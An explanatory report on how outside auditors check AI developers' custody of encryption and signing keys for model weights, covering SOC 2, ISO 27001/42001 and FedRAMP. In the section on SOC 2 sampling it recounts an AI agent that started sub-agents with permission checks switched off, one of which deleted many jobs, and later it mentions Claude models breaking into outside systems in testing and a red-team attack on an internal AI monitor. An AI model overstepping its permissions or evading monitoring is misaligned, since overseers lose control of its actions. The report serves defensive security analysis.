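# Third-party audits of AI developers' key management and model-weight signing

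## Keys, signatures and audits at an AI developer

An AI developer's most valuable files are its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. To protect the weights and the software that runs them, developers rely on cryptographic keys, which are secret values used to encrypt files, mark them as genuine, or give staff or other machines access to a system. Key custody refers to who or what holds a key and the rules for creating, using, replacing and destroying it.

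In a third-party audit of key management, someone outside the company examines how it stores and protects its cryptographic keys. This is usually part of a general security audit, in which an accounting firm or a certifier checks some of the keys. The developer then shows customers the audit report under a confidentiality agreement and everyone else a certificate. Weight signing, which means making a digital signature over a model's files so that recipients can detect later changes and identify the signer, also depends on a key that someone must protect.

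*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model. Several target the keys, or the people and machines with permission to use them, instead of trying to break the cryptography.

### The keys a model meets

After training, the weights are stored as files on a storage system. Encryption scrambles those files so that only someone with the right key can read them. For large files, engineers normally use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key $K_d$ encrypts the weights $W$, and a second key $K_m$ encrypts the data key. The storage system then holds $\mathrm{Enc}(K_d, W)$ and $\mathrm{Enc}(K_m, K_d)$, and someone who copies both still needs $K_m$ to read the weights.

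The second key usually lives in a key-management service (KMS), a server that encrypts and decrypts on request without handing out the key. Cloud companies rent out these services. The better-protected ones keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is designed to keep them from leaving.

Deploying the model requires decrypting the weights again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to do this inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. The environment sends the KMS a new public key and a remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. The KMS checks the attestation against its access policy, decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it so that only that environment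 can open it, and sends it back. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a reference design that follows the same steps. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a setup in which the company running the host machine can operate the service but cannot read the model.

A thief who takes only the encrypted files cannot use them without the data key, though he can store them and wait for a key to leak. But he may never need to see a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a KMS, decryption requires permission under the KMS policy rather than knowledge of the key. In their example, an intruder takes over a developer's administrator account at its cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights, identifies the key that protects them, edits the policy to give himself access and asks the KMS to decrypt. The HSM works as designed throughout, so an auditor who confirms that it holds the key has not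 ruled out this attack unless she has also checked who can edit the policy.

A developer can run the KMS on its own machines, where someone with a stolen cloud account can't reach it, but must then build it securely and expose it to an outside network. It can also run the KMS inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the KMS to run inside that environment. They add that some current environments make this hard because they lack permanent storage.

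The key that signs weights works with a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one number in the weights changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Older hash functions have failed to prevent such matches. RAND recounts how attackers exploited this weakness in one of them, MD5, to forge a certificate that appeared to carry Microsoft's signature. Outsiders can also use hashes directly. For example, OpenAI publishes the SHA-256 hash of the certificate behind its Mac applications so that a company's IT department can compare it with what is on its own machines.

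A public-key signature uses a private key $sk$, which the developer keeps secret, and a public key $pk$, which it publishes. The developer signs a model by computing $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, H(W))$, where $H(W)$ is the hash of the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(W), s)$, which succeeds only if the files are unchanged and the signer held $sk$. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for a single such signature that covers all of a model's files.

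The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, describes a scheme in which a developer can sign statements about a model's files, where the model came from and how it performs (CoSAI, 2025). A signature shows who made a claim, but somebody has to check by other means whether the claim is true.

Someone who steals the weight-signing key can alter a copy of the model, perhaps by training in a hidden behaviour, and pass it off as the developer's own release, harming the people who download it. The key does not give the thief the model itself.

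Software-signing keys use the same mathematics and sign applications, drivers and the server code that loads the weights. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 an automated build process with access to the company's Mac signing certificate downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a common software library. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, but treated it as compromised because a thief could have used it to make their own program look like genuine OpenAI software.

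The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to defend against the most capable states, would let only tested and signed code run on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Under this rule, anyone who can use the code-signing key for those machines would be much closer to running a program next to the decrypted weights.

A processor or its control software signs each remote attestation with its own private key, which traces back to the manufacturer or the cloud provider. A thief who obtains that key can forge an attestation that his machine is running the approved software and get the KMS to send it the data key. The developer does not hold this key and cannot rotate it. The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* lists the processor, the NVIDIA accelerator and Intel's verification service among the things a customer has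 to trust. An audit of the developer alone does not cover any of them.

Ordinary credentials are the passwords, security keys and access tokens that let staff and machines into everything else. An attacker who obtains one can reach whatever it opens, which in a bad case includes the KMS policy. People often leave credentials exposed, and RAND cites a figure of 5.5 unprotected secrets per 1,000 code changes on the software platform GitHub. The experts RAND interviewed also described "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments reach all relevant encryption keys in an emergency or for compliance. RAND is particularly worried about these accounts because they bypass the other defences and some of their holders know little about security. One remedy is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a request before it takes effect. Thiergart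 and colleagues want it for critical operations on the models they cover.

### Rotation and revocation

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. Revocation means declaring the old key invalid, so that systems stop accepting it. The two can happen weeks apart. When OpenAI announced on 10 April that it had been affected by the Axios incident, it already had new versions of its Mac applications signed with a new certificate. It put off fully revoking the old certificate until 8 May, because immediate revocation could have stopped customers from installing or first opening applications signed with it. In the meantime, OpenAI relied on Apple's notarisation, a separate approval that Macs check for before opening a new program, and blocked new approvals under the old certificate. The delay was reasonable, but an auditor who saw only that "the key was rotated" would have missed that the old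 certificate was not fully revoked for another four weeks.

Rotating encryption keys cannot protect a model once a thief has both the encrypted weights and the data key. It can limit how much one lost key exposes, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic accordingly advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. Their second reason is that each cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and weights are very large. AES-GCM, a common method, takes at most 64 GiB in a single message. A model of one trillion two-byte numbers fills about 2 terabytes, so engineers have to split it into at least thirty pieces and give each its own one-time value, never repeated under the same key.

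Developers also need to revoke permissions. If a developer retires a trusted execution environment after finding a flaw in it but forgets to remove it from the KMS policy, an attacker can start up the old version, break into it and request the data key with a valid remote attestation.

All this assumes that the developer knows what keys it has. Without an inventory, an auditor cannot tell which keys fall outside the audit's scope, the set of systems, keys, sites and dates it covers. The usual reference is *Recommendation for Key Management*, published by the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST, the fifth revision covers inventories of keys and certificates. A draft sixth revision (2025) adds a section on how to store keys.

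### Secrecy and integrity are separate

Encryption keeps model weights secret, while signing makes it possible to detect whether they have been altered. A developer that gives its weights away may sign them carefully and encrypt nothing. A developer that sells access to a secret model may encrypt the weights well but never sign them. An insider with permission to use the encryption key can then swap in altered weights, encrypt them properly and leave no cryptographic trace.

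Modern encryption methods such as AES-GCM also detect tampering, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, describes encryption as protecting both confidentiality and integrity. None of its six controls for the weights of deployed models mentions signing. Encryption does protect integrity against an outsider who lacks the key. But the same secret key both encrypts and authenticates the file, so anyone who can use that key can produce a replacement that passes the check, and a customer without it cannot check the file at all. A signature avoids both problems, provided that different people control the signing key and the encryption key. Developers can also use encryption and signing together. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design that encrypts and signs the weights before publishing them.

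A good audit result for either weight encryption or signing keys is therefore weak evidence about the other. In May 2026, malware got into two OpenAI employees' devices and from there into some of the company's source code repositories. OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that those repositories included signing certificates for its products. The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached production systems or intellectual property. Even a flawless audit that month would have missed the certificates if it had covered only the encryption of OpenAI's weights.

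### Five kinds of outside check

The word "audit" refers to several different activities. In the table below, "accreditation" means that an oversight body has formally recognized an auditor, certifier or laboratory as competent.

| Check | Who performs it | Who accredits them | What document results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's examination (SOC 2) | A licensed accounting firm | Licensing boards license the firm, and other accountants review its work | An audit report with the firm's opinion, normally confidential |
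| Management-system certification (ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, 42001 for AI) | A certification body | A national accreditation body, though some certifiers work without one | A certificate stating its scope |
| Validation of a cryptographic module (FIPS 140-3) | A testing laboratory, whose results NIST and its Canadian counterpart review | NIST's laboratory accreditation programme | A public certificate for a named version of the module |
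| Penetration test | A security firm that tries to break in | Usually nobody; voluntary schemes exist | A confidential list of findings, sometimes with a public summary |
| Code or design review | A security firm or independent researchers | Usually nobody | A report, which the client may publish in full |

Accreditation is oddly uneven, because outside bodies supervise the people who check paperwork and products, while penetration testers and code reviewers mostly rely on their reputations.

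The checks also cover different things. Laboratory validation tests the device that holds or uses a key, including its resistance to physical tampering at the higher levels. Thiergart and colleagues want the devices that encrypt traffic between a developer's sites to meet at least Level 3 of the standard's four levels, and want two such devices in series from different suppliers. But the laboratory doesn't check who at the developer may send commands to the device, which was the weak point in the case of the stolen administrator account. Accountants and certifiers do check permissions, but they work mainly from documents, interviews and samples of records, and seldom read the code.

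Code and design reviews suit claims that outsiders cannot check themselves. Amazon's cloud division says that its operators have no access to customers' data on its Nitro machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group as third-party verification of that claim. They go further for the program that handles decrypted weights, and want its source code open to every party with something to lose. Whoever compiles the program could still add code that is not in the source, so they recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program and can compare the two copies.

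Remote attestation does not replace a review of the program's code, because it confirms that the approved program is running, and that program may have a bug. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design does not defend against vulnerable code inside the protected environment or a compromised administrator of the key-release system. It adds that deployments with high demands may still need source review or a third-party audit.

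### Design, operation and effectiveness

An auditor can assess whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would do its job if everyone followed it. She can also assess whether people and machines did follow it over some period, or whether it would stop a particular attacker. In SOC 2, a Type 1 examination covers a control's design at one date, and a Type 2 examination also covers its operation over a period.

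The May incident at OpenAI illustrates the gap between a control's design and its operation. After the Axios incident, the company had chosen sensible new settings, including one that makes machines refuse software packages until they have been public for a minimum time. It was introducing them in phases. OpenAI says that the two affected devices did not have the settings yet, and that the settings would have prevented the download. A design review in early May would probably have approved the control, but a test of its operation would have caught the gap only if the sample had included machines still waiting for the change. RAND lists the general problem, a policy that nobody has properly put into practice, among its 38 routes to stolen weights.

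Effectiveness is harder to assess because it depends on the attacker. RAND defines its five security levels by the attackers a system could stop. A system at Security Level 2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals, one at Level 3 can probably stop most criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The outside checks are more demanding at higher levels. RAND calls for mandatory external reviews at Level 2. At Level 3 it adds continual penetration testing and an elite outside team that has access to the design and code and also acts as a malicious insider. At Level 4 testers actually try to extract the weights. RAND does not intend the levels as a compliance regime, and the experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought Level 3 measures would hold against anyone,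 while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

A penetration test comes closest to measuring effectiveness, but a successful break-in is much more conclusive than a failed one. If the testers reach the signing key, the control has failed, even if its documentation is in order. A failed attempt shows only that this team did not get in with this budget and under these rules. A few testers working for a few weeks are far less capable than the opponent Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

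## SOC 2 and ISO audits at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI sell to businesses, which ask their suppliers for a standard set of security documents. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 audit reports and certificates for ISO 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for its commercial products. The list doesn't include dates, issuers or scope, but customers can request the documents through the company's trust portal.

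Anthropic names Schellman Compliance, a certification body, as the issuer of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and makes the certificate available on its trust site. The company already held the certificate in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also mentioned CSA STAR Level 2, an outside assessment against the Cloud Security Alliance's controls for cloud services. The current list omits STAR, possibly just because the list is short.

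The SOC 2 audit report is harder to get. Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a consultancy's page with no official standing, says enterprise customers can request the report under a confidentiality agreement. That is the usual arrangement. The consultancy also advises customers to ask for a "bridge letter" if the report is more than twelve months old. This is the company's own statement, made without further testing, that its controls have not changed since the audit.

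OpenAI's public security pages describe a similar arrangement, with a SOC 2 Type 2 examination and ISO/IEC 27001 certification for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, and a trust portal for requesting the audit report. This list of products doesn't show which keys the audits covered. For example, OpenAI signed its Mac applications with the certificate it replaced after the Axios incident, and a customer would need the audit report to find out whether the auditor had tested the build system that used that certificate.

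### How an accountant tests key management

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2. Each criterion describes a result, and the company chooses its own controls to reach it. The security criteria are compulsory, and a company can add criteria on availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy.

To meet criterion CC6.1, the company must restrict access to its information assets. The accompanying guidance suggests protecting cryptographic keys while the company generates, stores, uses and destroys them. This guidance is not binding, so a company can meet CC6.1 without following every suggestion. CC6.2 and CC6.3 cover granting, changing and removing people's access, and CC8.1 covers changes to systems.

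Suppose a developer encrypts its weights with a data key and keeps the second key, $K_m$, in a KMS. Before the examination, management writes a description of the system and its controls. It might write that six engineers can edit the KMS policy, that a second employee must approve every request for access to the weights, and that the company replaces $K_m$ every year. The auditor judges whether the description is fair, whether the controls are well designed and, in a Type 2 examination, whether they worked throughout the period.

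The scope of a SOC 2 audit depends heavily on management's description of the system. The audit measures a company against its commitments to customers, which are mostly about customer data. A description can therefore be fair even if it covers the keys for customer data and omits the model weights. The customer would then receive a clean audit report that doesn't cover the developer's most valuable files.

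If the description does cover the weights, the auditor's work might look like this:

| Control in management's description | Evidence the auditor requests | What she does with it |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves access to weights | Every grant of access during the period, exported from the approval system | Picks 25 and checks each for a reason, an approval that came before the access, and an expiry time |
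| Only six named engineers can edit the KMS policy | The policy, the list of administrators and the log of policy changes | Compares the names with current job roles and traces some changes back to approved requests |
| The company removes leavers' access within a day | The personnel department's list of leavers and the account log | Compares the two dates for a sample of leavers |
| A manager reviews the administrators each quarter | The review records | Reads two of them and checks whether the company removed the people it meant to remove |
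| The company replaces $K_m$ once a year | The replacement record and the KMS log | Inspects the single event |

She also has to establish that each list is complete, for example by watching an employee run the export. Sampling a log cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts such a case from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

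The list that an auditor samples from can also determine the result. While OpenAI was phasing in new package settings, a sample drawn only from machines that already had them would have shown full compliance.

If one of the 25 grants has no approval, the auditor records an exception. She asks what happened, may test more grants, and looks for another control that would have caught the problem. Management can add a written response. She then decides whether the company still met the criterion.

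An unqualified opinion means that the auditor thinks the company met the criteria in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, she names an area where it did not. An adverse opinion means that she found widespread failures, and a disclaimer means that she could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. An audit report can list several exceptions and still give an unqualified opinion, so a customer who cares about keys should read the table of tests as well as the opinion. This assumes that the auditor did the tests, which critics of the compliance start-up Delve say did not always happen.

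Most developers also rent machines from cloud providers. Under the usual "carve-out" method, the auditor leaves the cloud provider's controls out of the examination and lists the ones the developer relies on. A customer who wants evidence about those controls has to ask for the cloud provider's own audit report.

### What a clean sample proves

Say that a fraction $p$ of all access grants lack proper approval, and the auditor picks $n$ grants at random and independently. The chance that she finds no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, she looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

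$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Grants tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For samples of more than about 20, $3/n$ gives nearly the same answer. One failure among 25 raises the upper bound from 11% to about 18%.

If the developer made 4,000 grants during the year, finding no bad grants in a sample of 25 is compatible with about 450 bad ones overall. That may be good enough for ordinary office systems, where the customer wants to know whether staff generally follow the rule. But a thief needs only one bad grant, and if exactly one of the 4,000 was the thief's, the chance that the sample includes it is $25/4000$, or about 0.6%.

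In practice, auditors often choose samples by judgement and make no formal claim about confidence. The formula also doesn't hold if the sample isn't random. Grants made in the same week tend to fail for the same reason, so an auditor who takes all 25 from one week for convenience learns mainly about that week.

When software enforces an approval rule, an auditor should test the software rather than count approvals. Anthropic describes its two-party control as automated: the employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the access expires by itself. If the software refuses requests that lack a second approval, checking 25 approved requests gives the auditor little more evidence than checking one. She should try to get in without an approval, then find out who can change the software and whether any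 route bypasses it. Such routes exist in real systems, and the same document lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

Sampling doesn't help with a master key that is used once a year. Companies often keep such a key offline and bring it out for a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure for creating or using an important key. There is one event to inspect, so $n = 1$ and the upper bound is 95%. A six-month audit period may contain no such event.

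Even many years of flawless annual ceremonies would not show whether somebody could have used the key on the other 364 days. To investigate this, an auditor can compare the HSM's own log of uses with the ceremony record. An extra entry in the log would matter far more than any failure rate. She can also attend the ceremony, inspect the HSM's settings, and establish who holds the cards or passwords that activate it and how many holders must act together.

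### ISO 27001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers how a company manages security risks. The company defines the scope of its management system, assesses the risks, chooses controls and compares them with the 93 reference controls in an annex to the standard.

Control 8.24 calls for the company to set and implement rules for using cryptography, including key management. Control 8.2 calls for it to restrict and manage privileged access rights, which are the powers of administrators, such as engineers who can edit a KMS policy. Each control is a single sentence, and neither requires an HSM or specifies key length or how often to replace keys.

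The company's statement of applicability lists the controls it considers necessary, the reasons for them, whether it has implemented them, and why it has left out any of the 93. A developer that encrypts anything could hardly justify leaving out control 8.24. But its entry for that control may only refer to its encryption policy, which may be about customer data.

In the first stage of certification, the certifier's auditors read the company's documents and check that it is ready for the second stage, when they examine whether it does what the documents require. For control 8.24, they might ask for the cryptography policy and the inventory of keys, then ask the people responsible for a few of those keys to show who can use each one and when the company last replaced it. For control 8.2, they might ask who approved several administrators' rights and who last reviewed them.

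The auditors record a departure from the standard or the company's own rules as a nonconformity. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it receives the certificate, and it usually needs a plan to correct a minor one. The certifier returns each year for a smaller audit and repeats the full audit every third year.

A customer normally sees only the ISO certificate, a page or two that states the scope and often the version of the statement of applicability. Companies tend to share the statement itself only under a confidentiality agreement, if at all, and they keep the certifier's working report private. A customer therefore learns less about any particular control from an ISO certificate than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which describes each test and its result. However, ISO certifiers give more weight than SOC 2 auditors to whether the company keeps looking for new risks and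 correcting its failures.

### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes the standards but does not certify anyone, and in most countries any firm can issue a certificate, even without accreditation. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States accredits Schellman. Accreditors like ANAB assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, a further standard for information security. They read the certifier's files, check that it doesn't also act as a consultant to the companies it certifies, and watch some of its auditors at work. Accreditors in different countries assess one another under an international agreement.

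A buyer can easily check whether a certificate carries an accreditor's mark and whether the accreditor lists the certifier for that standard. But the accreditor does not audit the client again, so ANAB can find Schellman's auditors competent without examining any of Anthropic's keys.

Accounting firms that perform SOC 2 audits undergo a peer review of a selection of their work every three years. Neither peer review nor licensing requirements test whether the person who examined a KMS policy understood what it allowed.

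### What ISO 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same kind of management system as ISO 27001 to AI. Its annex has 38 controls, covering areas such as responsibility for AI systems, their effects on people, their training data, their life cycle, and dealings with suppliers and customers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* presents this kind of certification as independent validation of the company's risk frameworks.

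None of ISO 42001's 38 controls is devoted to cryptographic keys or weight signing. The controls do cover documenting the resources a company's AI systems depend on, including data, tools and computers, and managing each system through deployment and operation. A certifier who follows this up may find a copy of the weights that the general security audit missed, or a model for which nobody is responsible. The standard is therefore a useful prompt for an inventory, but auditors still test the keys themselves under ISO 27001 or SOC 2.

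### Anthropic's published weight controls

Anthropic has published more about how it protects weights than can be learned from these certificates. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes an enhanced tier of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, with the model Claude Opus 4.

In an appendix on model-weight security in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic writes that it has tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, and to extend them to cover risks specific to weights. This does not establish that an auditor tested those extensions, because a programme can broadly align with SOC 2 while the audit covers only the part that handles customers' data.

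The appendix describes ten notable controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and attracts attention
- approval by a second employee for access to weights
- a rule that only pre-approved software runs on employees' devices
- hardware security keys for logging in
- a rule that only approved, company-managed devices can reach systems that hold weights
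- technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of networks by sensitivity
- central monitoring with automatic detection of anomalies
- rejection of sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials

Several of these would hinder the attack from the previous section, in which an intruder takes over an administrator's cloud account and gives himself permission to decrypt. Stolen credentials would not work from the intruder's own machine, and a session would last at most an hour. He might still succeed from an approved machine if one administrator could edit the KMS policy without a second person's approval. The second employee's approval is described as applying to access requests for weights "and other sensitive resources", without specifying whether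 these include KMS policies.

The list does not cover weight signing, who holds the keys that encrypt the weights, how Anthropic replaces those keys or whether it stores them in HSMs. The "hardware security keys" on the list are login tokens, not encryption keys. But the list includes only notable controls, so Anthropic may have others. In 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, including encryption, mandatory signatures on code changes in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and a build pipeline that verifies signatures. A company that signs its code has the tools to sign its weights too, but whether Anthropic does so is not public.

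In the appendix, Anthropic explicitly excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable abilities, and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It writes that defending against these attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

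The August 2026 report, which covers events through mid-July, keeps the same exclusions. According to rud.is, it contains ten controls of the same kind, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without revealing which six. The list in the February appendix had one visible redaction, attached to the second employee's approval. Withholding the caveats may well be sensible, since a thief could use them to find weaknesses, but readers can't tell how complete more than half of the controls are.

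According to rud.is, Anthropic also gives three reasons to expect that protecting its model weights will get harder. The company keeps adding computers from suppliers with uneven security, and attackers' AI tools improve faster than its defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models in other ways.

Anthropic's commitment to these controls has become less specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to protections at least as robust as ASL-3 but adds that the specifics may change. Earlier versions listed the required controls, an approach that the February report calls "overly rigid". Flexibility helps when attacks change quickly, but it leaves auditors without a fixed list of controls to test against. They would have to judge whether a replacement is as robust as the control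 it replaced.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also develop AI, so they could gain from having a copy of Claude. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this arrangement put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

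Habryka's argument starts from version 2.2 of the policy, which promised that ASL-3 models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and included corporate espionage teams among those attackers. He infers that the weights sit in many ordinary data centres because Claude is available in many ordinary cloud regions. He argues that if a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered a theft, a team there could alter access logs or redirect traffic and get virtually unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude, from which a competent team could extract the weights. He cites the confidential-inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as evidence that most defences against this were not yet standard practice.

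Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added in a brief message that a 14 May 2025 policy change addressed the concern.

Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it put ASL-3 into use.

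Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed with Clinton's later message that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. To support a broad reading of "insider", he cited a definition of insider threats from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams that steal from business partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability. Habryka agreed that the theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. He objected that the policy promised protection against a kind of attacker without exempting attackers who own the data centers.

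Most of the exchange concerned the word "insider". Habryka estimated that a definition including cloud staff would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka objected that the policy refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which is much broader than permission to use the weights themselves.

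Karnofsky then narrowed his position. He wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access and was unsure why the policy was worded as it was. He counted partner employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights among the attackers that Anthropic must withstand. He had the impression that the company was highly protected against them, but added that this judgement was not his to make.

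The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka's view of who counts as an insider. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy covers partners' environments under a separate heading. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, integrity checks, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. These requirements would make little sense if Anthropic had classed partners' staff as attackers it could not be expected to stop.

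Whether Anthropic broke the promise depends on what someone with physical access to the machine can do, which the thread could not settle. One commenter pointed to NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro machines, which found no gaps in Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. NCC Group's review covered what operators can do through Amazon's systems, so it is only limited evidence about a team that can open the case, and it is no evidence about Google or Microsoft.

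Another commenter noted that criminal groups commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. If the policy excludes everyone who can request access to weights, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against criminals who take over those people's accounts. Two-party authorisation would partly address this, since one stolen account would no longer be enough to gain access.

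The SOC 2 documents would not settle the dispute either. Under the carve-out method, Anthropic's audit report would leave out the cloud provider's controls. The provider's own report would cover them, but its auditor would rely heavily on records and statements from the provider's management, who are the attackers in Habryka's scenario.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification. The February 2026 appendix still claims protection against corporate espionage, still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and doesn't specify whether staff at a cloud provider can be insiders.

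### Has an outsider reviewed weight security?

An independent reviewer with access to the contracts and the machines could resolve much of this. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and had made "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic did not publish the auditors' names or findings, and an audit of the design would not show that the finished controls work.

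Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used this power for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Thezvi thought the Trust should at least use it next time.

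According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent third party must review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Version 3.4 of the policy ties "highly capable" to AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Redacted caveats on weight security would therefore not be enough on their own to trigger a review.

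METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined related subjects at Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding that the risk of AI automating research and development was very low. According to rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors AI activity inside Anthropic, and found several new vulnerabilities. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review the incidents in which Claude models broke into or attacked outside systems during testing.

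These reviews show that Anthropic will let outsiders see non-public material and reach unwelcome conclusions. None of them covers custody of the keys to its weights, and Anthropic has not announced one that does. It may have commissioned such work privately, as it did in 2025, and its penetration testers may well have tried to reach the weights. Customers and the public have Anthropic's own description of the ten controls, and certificates that do not mention weights.

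## FedRAMP assessments and validated cryptographic modules

US federal agencies generally need an authorisation under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, before using a cloud service. An outside assessor tests the service against a government catalogue of controls. Other agencies can reuse the results, but each still decides whether to use the service. The government chooses most of the controls, unlike in a SOC 2 examination, and a few of them deal directly with keys and signatures.

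FedRAMP used to classify services as Low, Moderate or High according to how much harm a breach could do. Its 2026 rules replace these levels with Classes A to D, as FedScoop reported, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old three. According to *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, FedRAMP states explicitly that a class indicates how much assurance a provider gives, not how secure its service is.

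FedRAMP also has two types of certification. Rev5 is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which RAND has adapted for AI developers. The newer type, 20x, relies more on automated checks. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

### Which AI services hold an authorisation

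The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Service | Level | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | High (Class D) | Rev5, through Palantir |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock, government regions | High | Through Amazon |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock, ordinary US regions | Moderate | Through Amazon |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI with Assured Workloads | High | Through Google |
| Claude Enterprise | None yet; Moderate "in process" | 20x, direct |
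| Anthropic's own API | None | None |
| ChatGPT FedRAMP and OpenAI API FedRAMP | Moderate (Class C) | 20x pilot, direct |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Low (Class B) | 20x, direct |

Amazon has also obtained a FedRAMP High authorisation that covers Meta's Llama models, according to FedScoop. In 2024 Microsoft announced the same level of authorisation for OpenAI's models in its government cloud, and in 2025 Google announced it for Gemini in its office software.

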